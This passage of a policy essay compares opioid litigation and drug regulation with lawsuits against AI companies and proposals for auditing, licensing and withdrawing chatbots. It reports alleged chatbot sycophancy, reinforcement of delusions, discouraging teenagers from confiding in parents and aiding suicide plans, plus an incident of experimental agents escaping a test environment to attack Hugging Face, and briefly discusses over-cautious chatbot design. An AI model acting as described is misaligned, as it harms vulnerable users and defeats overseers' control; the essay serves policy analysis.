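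Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020. It admitted that the first conspiracy began in May 2007, the month of the earlier plea, and lasted until at least March 2017. Purdue had told the DEA that it ran an effective programme against diversion, but it kept promoting opioids to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them. It also gave the DEA misleading information to support higher production quotas.

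The other two felonies involved kickbacks. Purdue had paid doctors speaking fees to induce them to prescribe more. It had also paid Practice Fusion, a medical-records company, to add software prompts that would encourage doctors to prescribe long-acting opioids.

For the first five of those years, Purdue was under a compliance agreement with the federal health department, a condition of the 2007 settlement. OxyContin sales reached about $3 billion in 2010, roughly twice their 2002 level.

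Purdue took in about $34 billion between 1996 and 2019, mostly from OxyContin. The penalties look very different depending on whether one counts the announced total or the cash the federal government was due to receive from the company:

| | Amount | Share of $34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 settlement, including the executives | $634.5 million | 1.9% |
| 2020 settlement, announced total | $8.3 billion | 24% |
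| 2020 settlement, direct payment to the federal government | $225 million | 0.7% |

The gap in the 2020 figures arose because Purdue was already bankrupt. Most of the total was in claims that competed with other creditors' claims, and the Justice Department agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion for money that went to states and communities instead. Sending the money there was sensible, but the headline figure greatly overstated what Purdue would pay as punishment.

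Nobody in the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, faced criminal charges. The Supreme Court later said that after 2007 the family withdrew about $11 billion from the company over a decade, roughly three-quarters of its assets, because they feared lawsuits would eventually reach them. Some of the money went on taxes, and family members deny wrongdoing. If the Court's account is right, the threat of liability changed the owners' behaviour mainly by leading them to move money out of the company.

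Executives at other companies have gone to prison. In January 2020 a judge sentenced John Kapoor, the founder of the smaller opioid maker Insys, to five and a half years for a scheme to bribe doctors.

### Sealed files and a public archive

Purdue's early settlements kept much of the evidence from the public. West Virginia, the first state to sue the company, settled for $10 million in 2004, and some of the files on the label's origins stayed sealed for another 13 years. Kentucky settled for $24 million in 2015 and agreed to destroy its copies of Purdue's documents. The health news site STAT had to go to court to get the surviving records, which included a deposition of Richard Sackler.

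Later settlements and bankruptcies required companies to publish their documents. In 2021 the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University opened the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which researchers used to reconstruct how Mallinckrodt built its coalition. Purdue's bankruptcy plan is due to add more than 30 million documents. Regulators and legislators can now see how the marketing worked, though most of this evidence arrived after prescribing had peaked.

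### Why governments used public nuisance

Individual patients and their families had sued Purdue since the early 2000s and nearly always lost. Purdue's lawyers argued that the patient had misused the drug, that a doctor had decided to prescribe it, or that something else had caused the injury. Some claims were also filed too late.

Governments could avoid most of these obstacles by suing for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. The government is the claimant, so a patient's misuse does not automatically defeat the case. It can prove harm with countywide statistics and ask for abatement, which means making the defendant pay to fix the problem. In opioid cases, that usually meant money for treatment and prevention.

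Oklahoma took such a claim against Johnson & Johnson to trial in 2019, before a judge without a jury. The judge found that the company's misleading marketing had created a nuisance and ordered it to pay $572 million, which he later reduced to $465 million after correcting an arithmetic error. In November 2021 the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision five to one. It held that Oklahoma's nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of a lawful product. The company could not control its drugs after selling them, and its brands made up only about 3% of the state's opioid prescriptions.

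The Oklahoma justices reasonably worried that if selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance, a judge could make almost any manufacturer pay for a social problem, without the limits legislators have placed on product-liability claims. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product-liability law bars similar claims against pharmacies.

But a claim that might fail on appeal can still lead to a settlement when thousands of governments bring it at once. Three months after winning in Oklahoma, Johnson & Johnson completed a national settlement of up to $5 billion. Drug wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion. Cases against other companies continue. In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million over its supply of opioids to settle a case the Justice Department brought in 2024, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

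### The Purdue settlement today

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Under its first plan, the Sacklers would have paid up to $6 billion and received protection from all civil opioid lawsuits, including those of people who had not agreed to the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4 because the family was not itself bankrupt. The dissenting justices feared that victims would get less money, or none. Judges are still working out how the ruling affects other bankruptcies, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

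Victims ended up with at least as much under a new plan, worth about $7.4 billion, which a judge approved in November 2025. The Sacklers are to pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years, and creditors who reject the deal keep the right to sue them. Roughly $850 million is for individual victims. Under the plan, a new company, Knoa Pharma, takes over Purdue's business and must use its profits to address the opioid crisis. Its board appointed Michael Goettler as chief executive in July 2026, according to Knoa Pharma (2026).

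### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states used the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the coordination to earlier cases over opioids and tobacco.

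The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without good grounds. They object to its assurances to parents, its claims that the product is trustworthy and reliable, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ it gave its app. They also accuse the company of creating a false impression of safety with its nonprofit status, which they say it has largely abandoned, and with an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

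The states' second group of allegations concerns engagement. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it simulate human emotion so that people would trust it and use it more, even as it reinforced delusions or helped users plan violence. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told it. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

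The suits rest mainly on state consumer protection laws, which forbid deceptive and unfair business practices. Montana also invokes its privacy law. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some want a court to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI shows that they are aligned with human values. That restriction would go far beyond correcting misleading advertisements.

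OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted industry-wide policies, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT was for people aged 13 and over and that those under 18 needed a parent's permission, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

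### What Florida alleges

Florida had sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, then states, "Not so." It names Sam Altman as a defendant, whereas none of Purdue's owners was a defendant in the 2007 case. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

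Some of the statements Florida objects to would be much easier to prove false than others. OpenAI wrote that safety was "core to our mission", a vague claim that a judge might treat as ordinary corporate self-praise. Its message that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default is more specific, so a court could compare it with how the product behaved. Neither is as precise as Purdue's claim that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted.

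Florida also alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people talking, gather training data and sell subscriptions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Florida says ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the chatbot flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages.

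These figures describe ChatGPT's behaviour, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI says it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it had combined training signals badly and trusted the wrong tests. Florida claims direct knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". Its case about the product draws largely on news stories, published studies and other people's lawsuits, some of them about chatbots in general. For instance, Florida cites the MIT trial, which could not show whether heavy use made people lonelier.

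The West Virginia and Kentucky cases against Purdue also came before the most revealing documents were public. Deliberate manipulation by OpenAI is so far only alleged, but if Florida and the other states reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, they can ask for the company's internal messages about engagement.

### What California learned from OpenAI

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about how OpenAI tests its models. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. California claims that the incident contradicts OpenAI's assurances of secure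 testing and constant monitoring.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference does not prove concealment, but it illustrates how legal pressure can produce information that companies do not disclose voluntarily. California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

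Florida and California both claim public nuisance. The Oklahoma court's objection about control is weaker here, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change or withdraw it at any time, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not recall a tablet from someone's medicine cabinet. The claim is even stronger for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not sold those agents to anyone. A judge could still decide that nuisance law is unsuited to the problem and leave it to legislators.

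### The families, Character.AI and Meta

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and there are now dozens of private cases. Bernard and Hendrix report that four of these, filed on 14 October 2026 with help from a group called Tech Justice Law, are expected to join the coordinated proceedings in California.

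Megan Garcia brought the first prominent chatbot case in October 2024, when she sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, without disclosing the terms. No court decided whether the chatbot had caused any of the deaths.

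In August 2026, according to Levy, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children in a settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. The payment is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. However, the settlement is not a court finding, and Meta's products, such as Facebook and Instagram, mainly show people material from other users, while ChatGPT writes its own answers.

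### Blaming the user

Opioid makers and AI companies have both blamed harm on people who misused their products. In 2001 Richard Sackler wrote of people who abused OxyContin: "They are the culprits and the problem. They are reckless criminals." Purdue's lawyers made the same argument in court, and it helped them defeat many individual claims.

OpenAI used a version of this defence in November 2025, in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. It attributed the harm at least partly to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for help with self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

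Misuse is a problem in both industries. People crushed OxyContin to get high, and Florida's examples include a gunman who allegedly asked ChatGPT about his weapon minutes before killing two people at Florida State University. A company can't prevent every crime committed with a useful product, and much of the information such a person asks for may be easy to find elsewhere.

The defence weakens when the company could foresee the misuse and had some power to stop it. The 117 sales notes suggest that Purdue heard early on about people crushing its pills, and its 2020 plea established that it kept marketing to prescribers it suspected. OpenAI can notice danger more easily than Purdue could, because its software receives every message. A suicidal teenager who turns to a chatbot for comfort is also using it in much the way its makers could expect, even if the terms of use forbid it.

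Purdue blamed people who misused its tablets, but that defence did not apply to patients who became addicted while taking them as directed. A similar defence would be even weaker for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, because there was no outside user to blame.

### Would a company expect to pay?

A penalty deters a company only if the company expects the penalty to outweigh the gain. Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance of punishment, *t* the delay in years and *r* the yearly rate at which the company discounts future money. The penalty must exceed *G* × (1 + *r*)ᵗ / *p*.

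Suppose a harmful practice earns $1 billion and has a 30% chance of leading to a penalty. To make the practice unprofitable on average, an immediate penalty would have to exceed about $3.3 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, a penalty 11 years later, the time between OxyContin's launch and Purdue's first plea, would have to exceed about $7.8 billion. A penalty after three years would have to exceed about $4.2 billion.

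Plaintiffs have moved faster against AI companies. The Raines sued less than three years after ChatGPT came out, and ten states had followed within four years of the launch. But an early lawsuit doesn't guarantee an early penalty, and the size of any penalty is very hard to predict. Florida allows up to $10,000 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if a judge counted 20 misleading statements as the violations, and $10 billion if the judge counted a million Florida users instead.

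The need to prove causation adds to the uncertainty, because a family has to show that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, often of someone who was already ill or in distress. For opioids, economists could eventually compare states that had received more OxyContin with states that had received less. ChatGPT reached every state at the same time, so researchers can't make the same comparison. States suing over deceptive advertising can often avoid having to prove causation, because many consumer protection laws allow penalties for a misleading claim without proof that it injured anyone in particular.

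Confidential settlements also weaken deterrence. Competitors learn little about what conduct led Character.AI to pay, and researchers don't see the documents. The Purdue cases followed the same pattern for more than a decade. Families may need the money and privacy, though, and nobody should expect them to refuse a fair offer for the public's benefit.

### Changes that followed the lawsuits

Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018 and cut its sales force by more than half. By then hundreds of governments had sued it, but prescribing had also been falling for years, so the company was ending promotion in a shrinking market. In the decade after its first guilty plea, Purdue had committed the crimes it admitted in its second.

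AI companies have reacted sooner. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them that September. In October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI said it would stop teenagers from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Meta urged its competitors to adopt measures similar to those in its settlement. If they did, Meta would also avoid bearing the cost alone.

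Companies added protections after families sued, and the timing suggests that the lawsuits had some effect. But the companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025, parents testified to the Senate and the FTC demanded information from chatbot companies, and the following month California passed a law on companion chatbots. The evidence doesn't show how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

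Liability also did not end OpenAI's interest in growth. Employees said the company set its target of 5% more daily users about two months after the Raines sued. The protections a company announces may fail, as the parental alerts did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

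## Safeguards against the opioid failures and their use for AI

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but other safeguards can act before a company sells a product or while people are using it. Most of these safeguards have been used to regulate opioids or other drugs.

### Proof before sale

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Congress then required drug companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The FDA had refused to approve thalidomide, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, puts the number of affected births in the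 United States at 17.

The argument for copying this system is that a company that cannot sell without approval has a strong incentive to produce the evidence the regulator wants. Once the product is on sale, the regulator's power drops sharply, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which drew on a workshop of experts on drugs and AI. The FDA also evaluates whether a drug works, whereas AI policy has focused on risk and seldom requires developers to prove a benefit.

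Even so, when asked whether the country needed an FDA for AI, many of the workshop's participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form". A drug company tests its drug against a named disease, but a general-purpose model has no set list of uses, so nobody can test every use in advance. AI Now thinks approval suits particular applications better. For example, a trial can check whether a chatbot sold as therapy works as claimed.

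OxyContin passed the FDA's review, which is the obvious objection to relying on regulatory approval. The agency had the power to refuse, but it accepted two weeks of placebo-controlled evidence on repeated use and a sentence about abuse that no study supported. The value of approval depends on the questions the regulator asks. An AI regulator that accepted tests of emotional reliance on simulated users would repeat the mistake. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the test for regulatory capture, and Carson Ezell examine this problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* cites them on how hard it is to list every safety requirement for a technology whose risks are new.

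*Certified Safe* proposes a process modelled on aircraft certification. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no model had reached when the proposal appeared. The developer would need permission before training began. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for release.

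Requiring permission early matters because a model can do damage before anyone buys it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a check at release would have come too late. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, though their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

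Speed is a serious practical problem for FDA-style review of AI. FDA staff have 6 to 10 months to review a new drug, while Anthropic announced a successor to Claude Fable 5.1 within about three months of releasing it. At the FDA's pace, a model would be out of date before it could legally be released. A workable AI regime would probably need to clear small updates within days and save full review for large jumps in ability or new uses. Someone would then have to decide which updates are small, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have looked small.

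### Evidence the seller does not control

Approval does not help much if the seller chooses which results the regulator and the public see. Drug regulation partly addresses this through trial registration, which requires a company to record a trial and its main measure of success before the results are in.

Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 why this is useful. They compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with their published versions. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, because companies had left many failures unpublished and presented others as successes. The comparison required the FDA's list of every trial.

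An AI developer could likewise register its main safety tests and pass marks before it finished training a model, then publish every result. Readers would learn which tests were abandoned and which thresholds changed after the model crossed them. Testers also need to look for behaviour nobody predicted, since it includes some of the worst, but they could label those results as exploratory.

Pooled funding deals with a different weakness, the tester's dependence on one client. Since 2005, Italy has made drug companies pay 5% of what they spend on promotion into a public fund, and the drug regulator awards the money to independent researchers. The opioid studies the FDA ordered in 2013 also used pooled money, but the manufacturers' consortium carried them out. Pooling prevents any one company from controlling a study, but an interest that all the companies share, such as keeping the measured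 rate of addiction low, can still influence the research unless somebody else runs it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier developers, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions. The paper recommends this soon for the leading developers.
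- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would reduce that trust further, until auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

Purdue assured the DEA that its programme against diversion worked while it was still promoting opioids to prescribers it suspected. An auditor who relied on the company's account might have passed the programme, but one who could compare the list of suspected prescribers with the sales visits would have found the problem quickly.

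Brundage and colleagues also propose that audits cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, and that findings expire when the model changes. They want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and an official body to audit the auditors. Under the White House accord, companies promised auditors but none of these protections, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing the promise.

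### Studies and training after the launch

Some harms appear only after months of use, so a regulator needs a way to keep learning about a product while it is on sale. The long-term opioid studies were far too slow, since companies kept selling opioids for the 12 years between the FDA's order and the new labels.

The FDA's main programme for reducing opioid risks also fell short. From 2012 it required makers of long-acting opioids to pay for courses on safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take them. James Heyward and colleagues obtained nearly 10,000 pages of the programme's records and reviewed them in 2020. The FDA had aimed to train 60% of about 320,000 prescribers within four years, but after five years 88,316 (27.6%) had finished a course. Neither the agency nor the companies could tell whether the training had changed prescribing or prevented any overdoses, because the studies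 they had set up could not show either effect.

A stricter programme for fast-acting fentanyl products, which required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol, also had problems. The products were only for cancer patients whose bodies were already used to opioids, because the drugs could easily stop other people's breathing. In 2019 Jeffrey Rollman and colleagues reported estimates that 35% to 55% of the patients receiving them were not opioid-tolerant. The FDA had seen warning signs for years without making substantial changes.

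Break reminders and parental controls for chatbots resemble the voluntary courses, because they leave the product largely unchanged and depend on other people to act. A regulator that accepts such measures should at least decide beforehand how to find out whether they work.

AI developers could answer that question much faster than opioid makers. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a warmer personality raises the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week from 0.15%, OpenAI's 2025 estimate, to 0.20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is

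*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With *p*₁ = 0.0015 and *p*₂ = 0.0020, this comes to about 110,000. Two groups of that size are 0.02% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Developers already assign users at random to different versions to see which one people prefer. A regulator could require them to measure loneliness and distress in the same way, over six months instead of a few days, and to let outside researchers analyse the data. Any such trial would need informed consent and a rule for stopping early if one group did badly.

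### Distance from industry money

Curtis Wright joined Purdue about a year after leaving the FDA. A waiting period of two or three years would have removed the most obvious temptation, but it would also make public jobs less attractive. AI Now acknowledges that agencies that try to close the revolving door can struggle to hire skilled people, especially in fast-moving fields. A government that imposes long waiting periods on its AI testers will probably have to pay them more. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for auditors, whether they are moving to or from industry.

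Jonathan Marks, a lawyer and bioethicist at Pennsylvania State University, would go much further. In *The Perils of Partnership* (2019) he argues that public bodies should by default keep apart from the industries they regulate or study, and should not take their money or form partnerships with them. He considers disclosure insufficient because an institution that openly accepts a gift still has a reason to please the giver. It may also drift towards questions that do not threaten its partner. A partnership on opioids, for instance, might look for new painkillers without examining how opioids are marketed.

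In 2017, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a research partnership with drug companies on opioids and pain. In April 2018, after advisers raised ethical concerns, it decided not to take the companies' cash. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had been less careful. The New York Times reported in 2023 that they had accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family while advising on opioid policy.

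The FDA does not meet Marks's standard. Companies pay fees for the review of their drugs, and AI Now cites an estimate that fees fund 65% of the agency's work, which is about right for human drugs, but the share for the whole agency is nearer half. The fees pay for enough reviewers to work quickly. But the FDA renegotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. An AI regulator could charge fees without this weakness if Congress set the amount and companies had no say in how the agency spent the money.

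Complete separation is harder in AI because testers need the companies' models and may need their computers. AI Now notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out most of the computing power an auditor would use, also sell products the auditor would examine. A legal right of access would help more than a ban on gifts. The UK AI Security Institute now tests models by agreement with developers, so a developer that disliked its findings could refuse the next test.

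### Whistleblowers

Staff often know about a problem before any regulator does. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Such suits contributed to a $225 million settlement with the opioid maker Insys in 2019. Mark Radcliffe, a former Purdue sales manager, alleged in another such suit that the company had misled doctors about OxyContin's strength compared with MS Contin. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a general release he had signed when he left Purdue barred his suit, because the government already knew of the allegations.

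Until May 2024, OpenAI also used exit agreements that asked departing employees never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company did not act on these concerns.

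The False Claims Act applies only when the government has paid for something because of false claims, which rules out most harm to chatbot users. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. An AI law modelled on the Insys cases would also have to cover ordinary consumer harm, cancel any contract that stops staff from talking to regulators, and give those who report a share of the penalties.

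### Liability and insurance

Compulsory insurance could make a company pay for risk before anyone is hurt, because an insurer that expects large claims will raise the premium or demand changes. Such pressure did little to restrain opioid sellers. When governments sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the wholesaler Masters, the companies' insurers refused to defend them. In 2022 the supreme courts of Delaware and Ohio sided with the insurers because the policies covered claims for bodily injury and the governments were suing over their own spending.

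Health insurers might have been a second check by refusing to pay for long-term prescriptions. AI Now credits doctors and insurers with stopping some drugs that the FDA should have examined more closely. Opioid manufacturers tried to influence both groups. They trained and paid doctors, and the New York Times reported in 2024 that Purdue and other makers had paid rebates to the companies that manage drug benefits in return for fewer limits on prescriptions.

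AI insurance is at an early stage. Insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on these requests quickly and to require developers that sell to them to carry explicit AI cover. An insurer that had to pay for AI losses would want a good audit, which would give auditors a client other than the developer. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has a short loss record. The largest conceivable losses would bankrupt any insurer, so insurance is better suited to harms such as stolen data and injured users than to catastrophes.

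The law on who pays for harm caused by AI is also unsettled. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus. In a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even if its agents acted on their own. The SAFE AI Act would settle the question by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

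### The 2010 tablet and the turn to heroin

In August 2010, Purdue released a new OxyContin tablet that, as intended, was difficult to crush and turned to gel in water. An FDA advisory panel that reviewed the follow-up studies in 2020 broadly agreed that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but most members saw no good evidence that it had reduced overdoses.

Many people who could no longer crush OxyContin bought heroin. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the crush-resistant tablet was introduced, and climbed faster where heroin had been easier to get. They estimated that each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared states and found the largest increases in heroin deaths where people had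 misused OxyContin most. Research on shipments of generic oxycodone disputes how much of this was due to OxyContin itself, but the timing is hard to explain without the new tablet.

A safer tablet in 1996 might have kept many people from starting to inject or snort the drug. By 2010 many were already addicted, and few of them could get treatment. Buprenorphine reduces craving and the risk of overdose, but a doctor needed special permission to prescribe it for addiction and could treat at most 100 patients at a time.

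### Cutting doses too fast

The second correction affected patients who took opioids as prescribed. In 2016 the CDC advised primary care doctors to avoid raising doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day or more without careful justification. It also recommended gradually reducing doses when the harms of treatment outweighed the benefits. The guideline was voluntary, but some states and health systems turned it into dose limits with few exceptions. Doctors stopped or rapidly reduced opioids for patients who had taken high doses for years, and by 2019 the people who wrote the guideline were warning against this.

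*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) used insurance records from 2010 to 2018 to examine what happened after patients' opioid doses were reduced or stopped. The researchers selected 199,836 people who had been on a steady dose for six months and showed no sign of misuse, because doctors are more likely to taper patients who are already having problems. They then adjusted for differences in age, dose, mental illness and other factors. The table gives the share of patients with a recorded overdose, suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts over about the next ten months.

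| Daily dose at the start, in morphine equivalents | Dose kept stable | Dose tapered |
|---|---|---|
| 50–89 mg | 0.69% | 0.62% |
| 90–199 mg | 1.02% | 1.23% |
| 200 mg or more | 1.25% | 1.64% |
| All patients | 0.96% | 1.10% |

Overall, tapering was associated with about one extra case per 670 patients. The increase came from patients on higher doses, the group the dose limits targeted. Among patients who stopped abruptly, the rate was 1.28%, not significantly different from that of the stable group. This is weak reassurance because fewer than 2% of the cases studied were abrupt stops and the margin of error was wide.

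In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) compared the same 19,377 patients before and after their opioid doses were tapered. One to two years after a taper began, their rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher than before it, and their rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between patients, such as sex or family history, but it cannot rule out that doctors began tapering because a patient was getting worse.

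Other studies, however, have linked reducing or stopping opioids to a lower risk of overdose. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* followed patients who had only recently reached long-term use of higher doses. Those whose doctors began to taper within three months had a lower risk of overdose over the next year. CDC (2022) also cites a study in which stopping for at least three months was associated with about half the risk of overdose, and another in which stopping lowered the risk of overdose but raised the risk of suicide. None of these studies was randomised. The most plausible explanation is that reducing the dose is safer before the patient's body and life have adapted to a high dose, and that later reductions need time and support.

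The CDC revised its guideline in November 2022. It removed the 90-milligram threshold from its recommendations and said nobody should treat them as rigid rules. For patients who had taken opioids for a year or more, it suggested reducing the dose by about 10% a month or more slowly, and it advised against stopping abruptly unless the patient's life was in danger.

### Withdrawing a chatbot people rely on

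A chatbot causes no known physical withdrawal, so the tapering studies cannot predict what happens when a company removes one, but they are a reason to measure it. The evidence so far is limited. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users, some of whom described the loss as a death. The survey cannot show how common such grief is because it included only people willing to discuss it.

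Companies have tried both sudden and gradual withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after they protested. It retired the model in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share is still hundreds of thousands of people. Character.AI came closer to a taper in November 2025, when it limited teenagers to two hours of open-ended conversation a day and lowered the limit over several weeks before ending these conversations entirely.

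Gradual withdrawal is wrong when the product is actively dangerous. If a model is coaching people towards suicide, more people will die each week it stays available, so the company should remove it at once and focus on reaching the heaviest users, for instance with human support. Quick removal is also safer soon after release, when fewer people depend on the model. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, so few people could have come to depend on it, but users had months to grow attached to the earlier flattering version that replaced it.

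Restrictions can also send people elsewhere, as the new OxyContin tablet did. Suppose a rule closes a chatbot to some of its users, a share *s* of them move to an alternative, and the alternative is *k* times as harmful per person. Total harm falls only if *s* × *k* is less than 1. If the alternative is four times as harmful, the rule increases total harm when more than a quarter of those users switch. Evans and colleagues' estimate for OxyContin implies a product of about 1. Nobody knows either number for chatbots, but alternatives are easy to find. A teenager shut out of ChatGPT can open a companion app with weaker safeguards or download a free model that has none.

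Italy provided a small test in 2023, when its privacy regulator forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around the block. The programmers lost some useful work, and the privacy rules did not protect people who evaded them. But OpenAI added an age check and clearer privacy information before it returned, which it might not have done if the regulator had only asked.

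Too much caution harms people even when nobody switches. A chatbot that ends every conversation at the first mention of suicide would avoid saying anything harmful, but would also cut off people who had told no one else. A regulator that counts only bad answers will push developers towards that design. The CDC's experience suggests measuring what happens to the people affected, including those who leave, before a cautious recommendation becomes a fixed limit.
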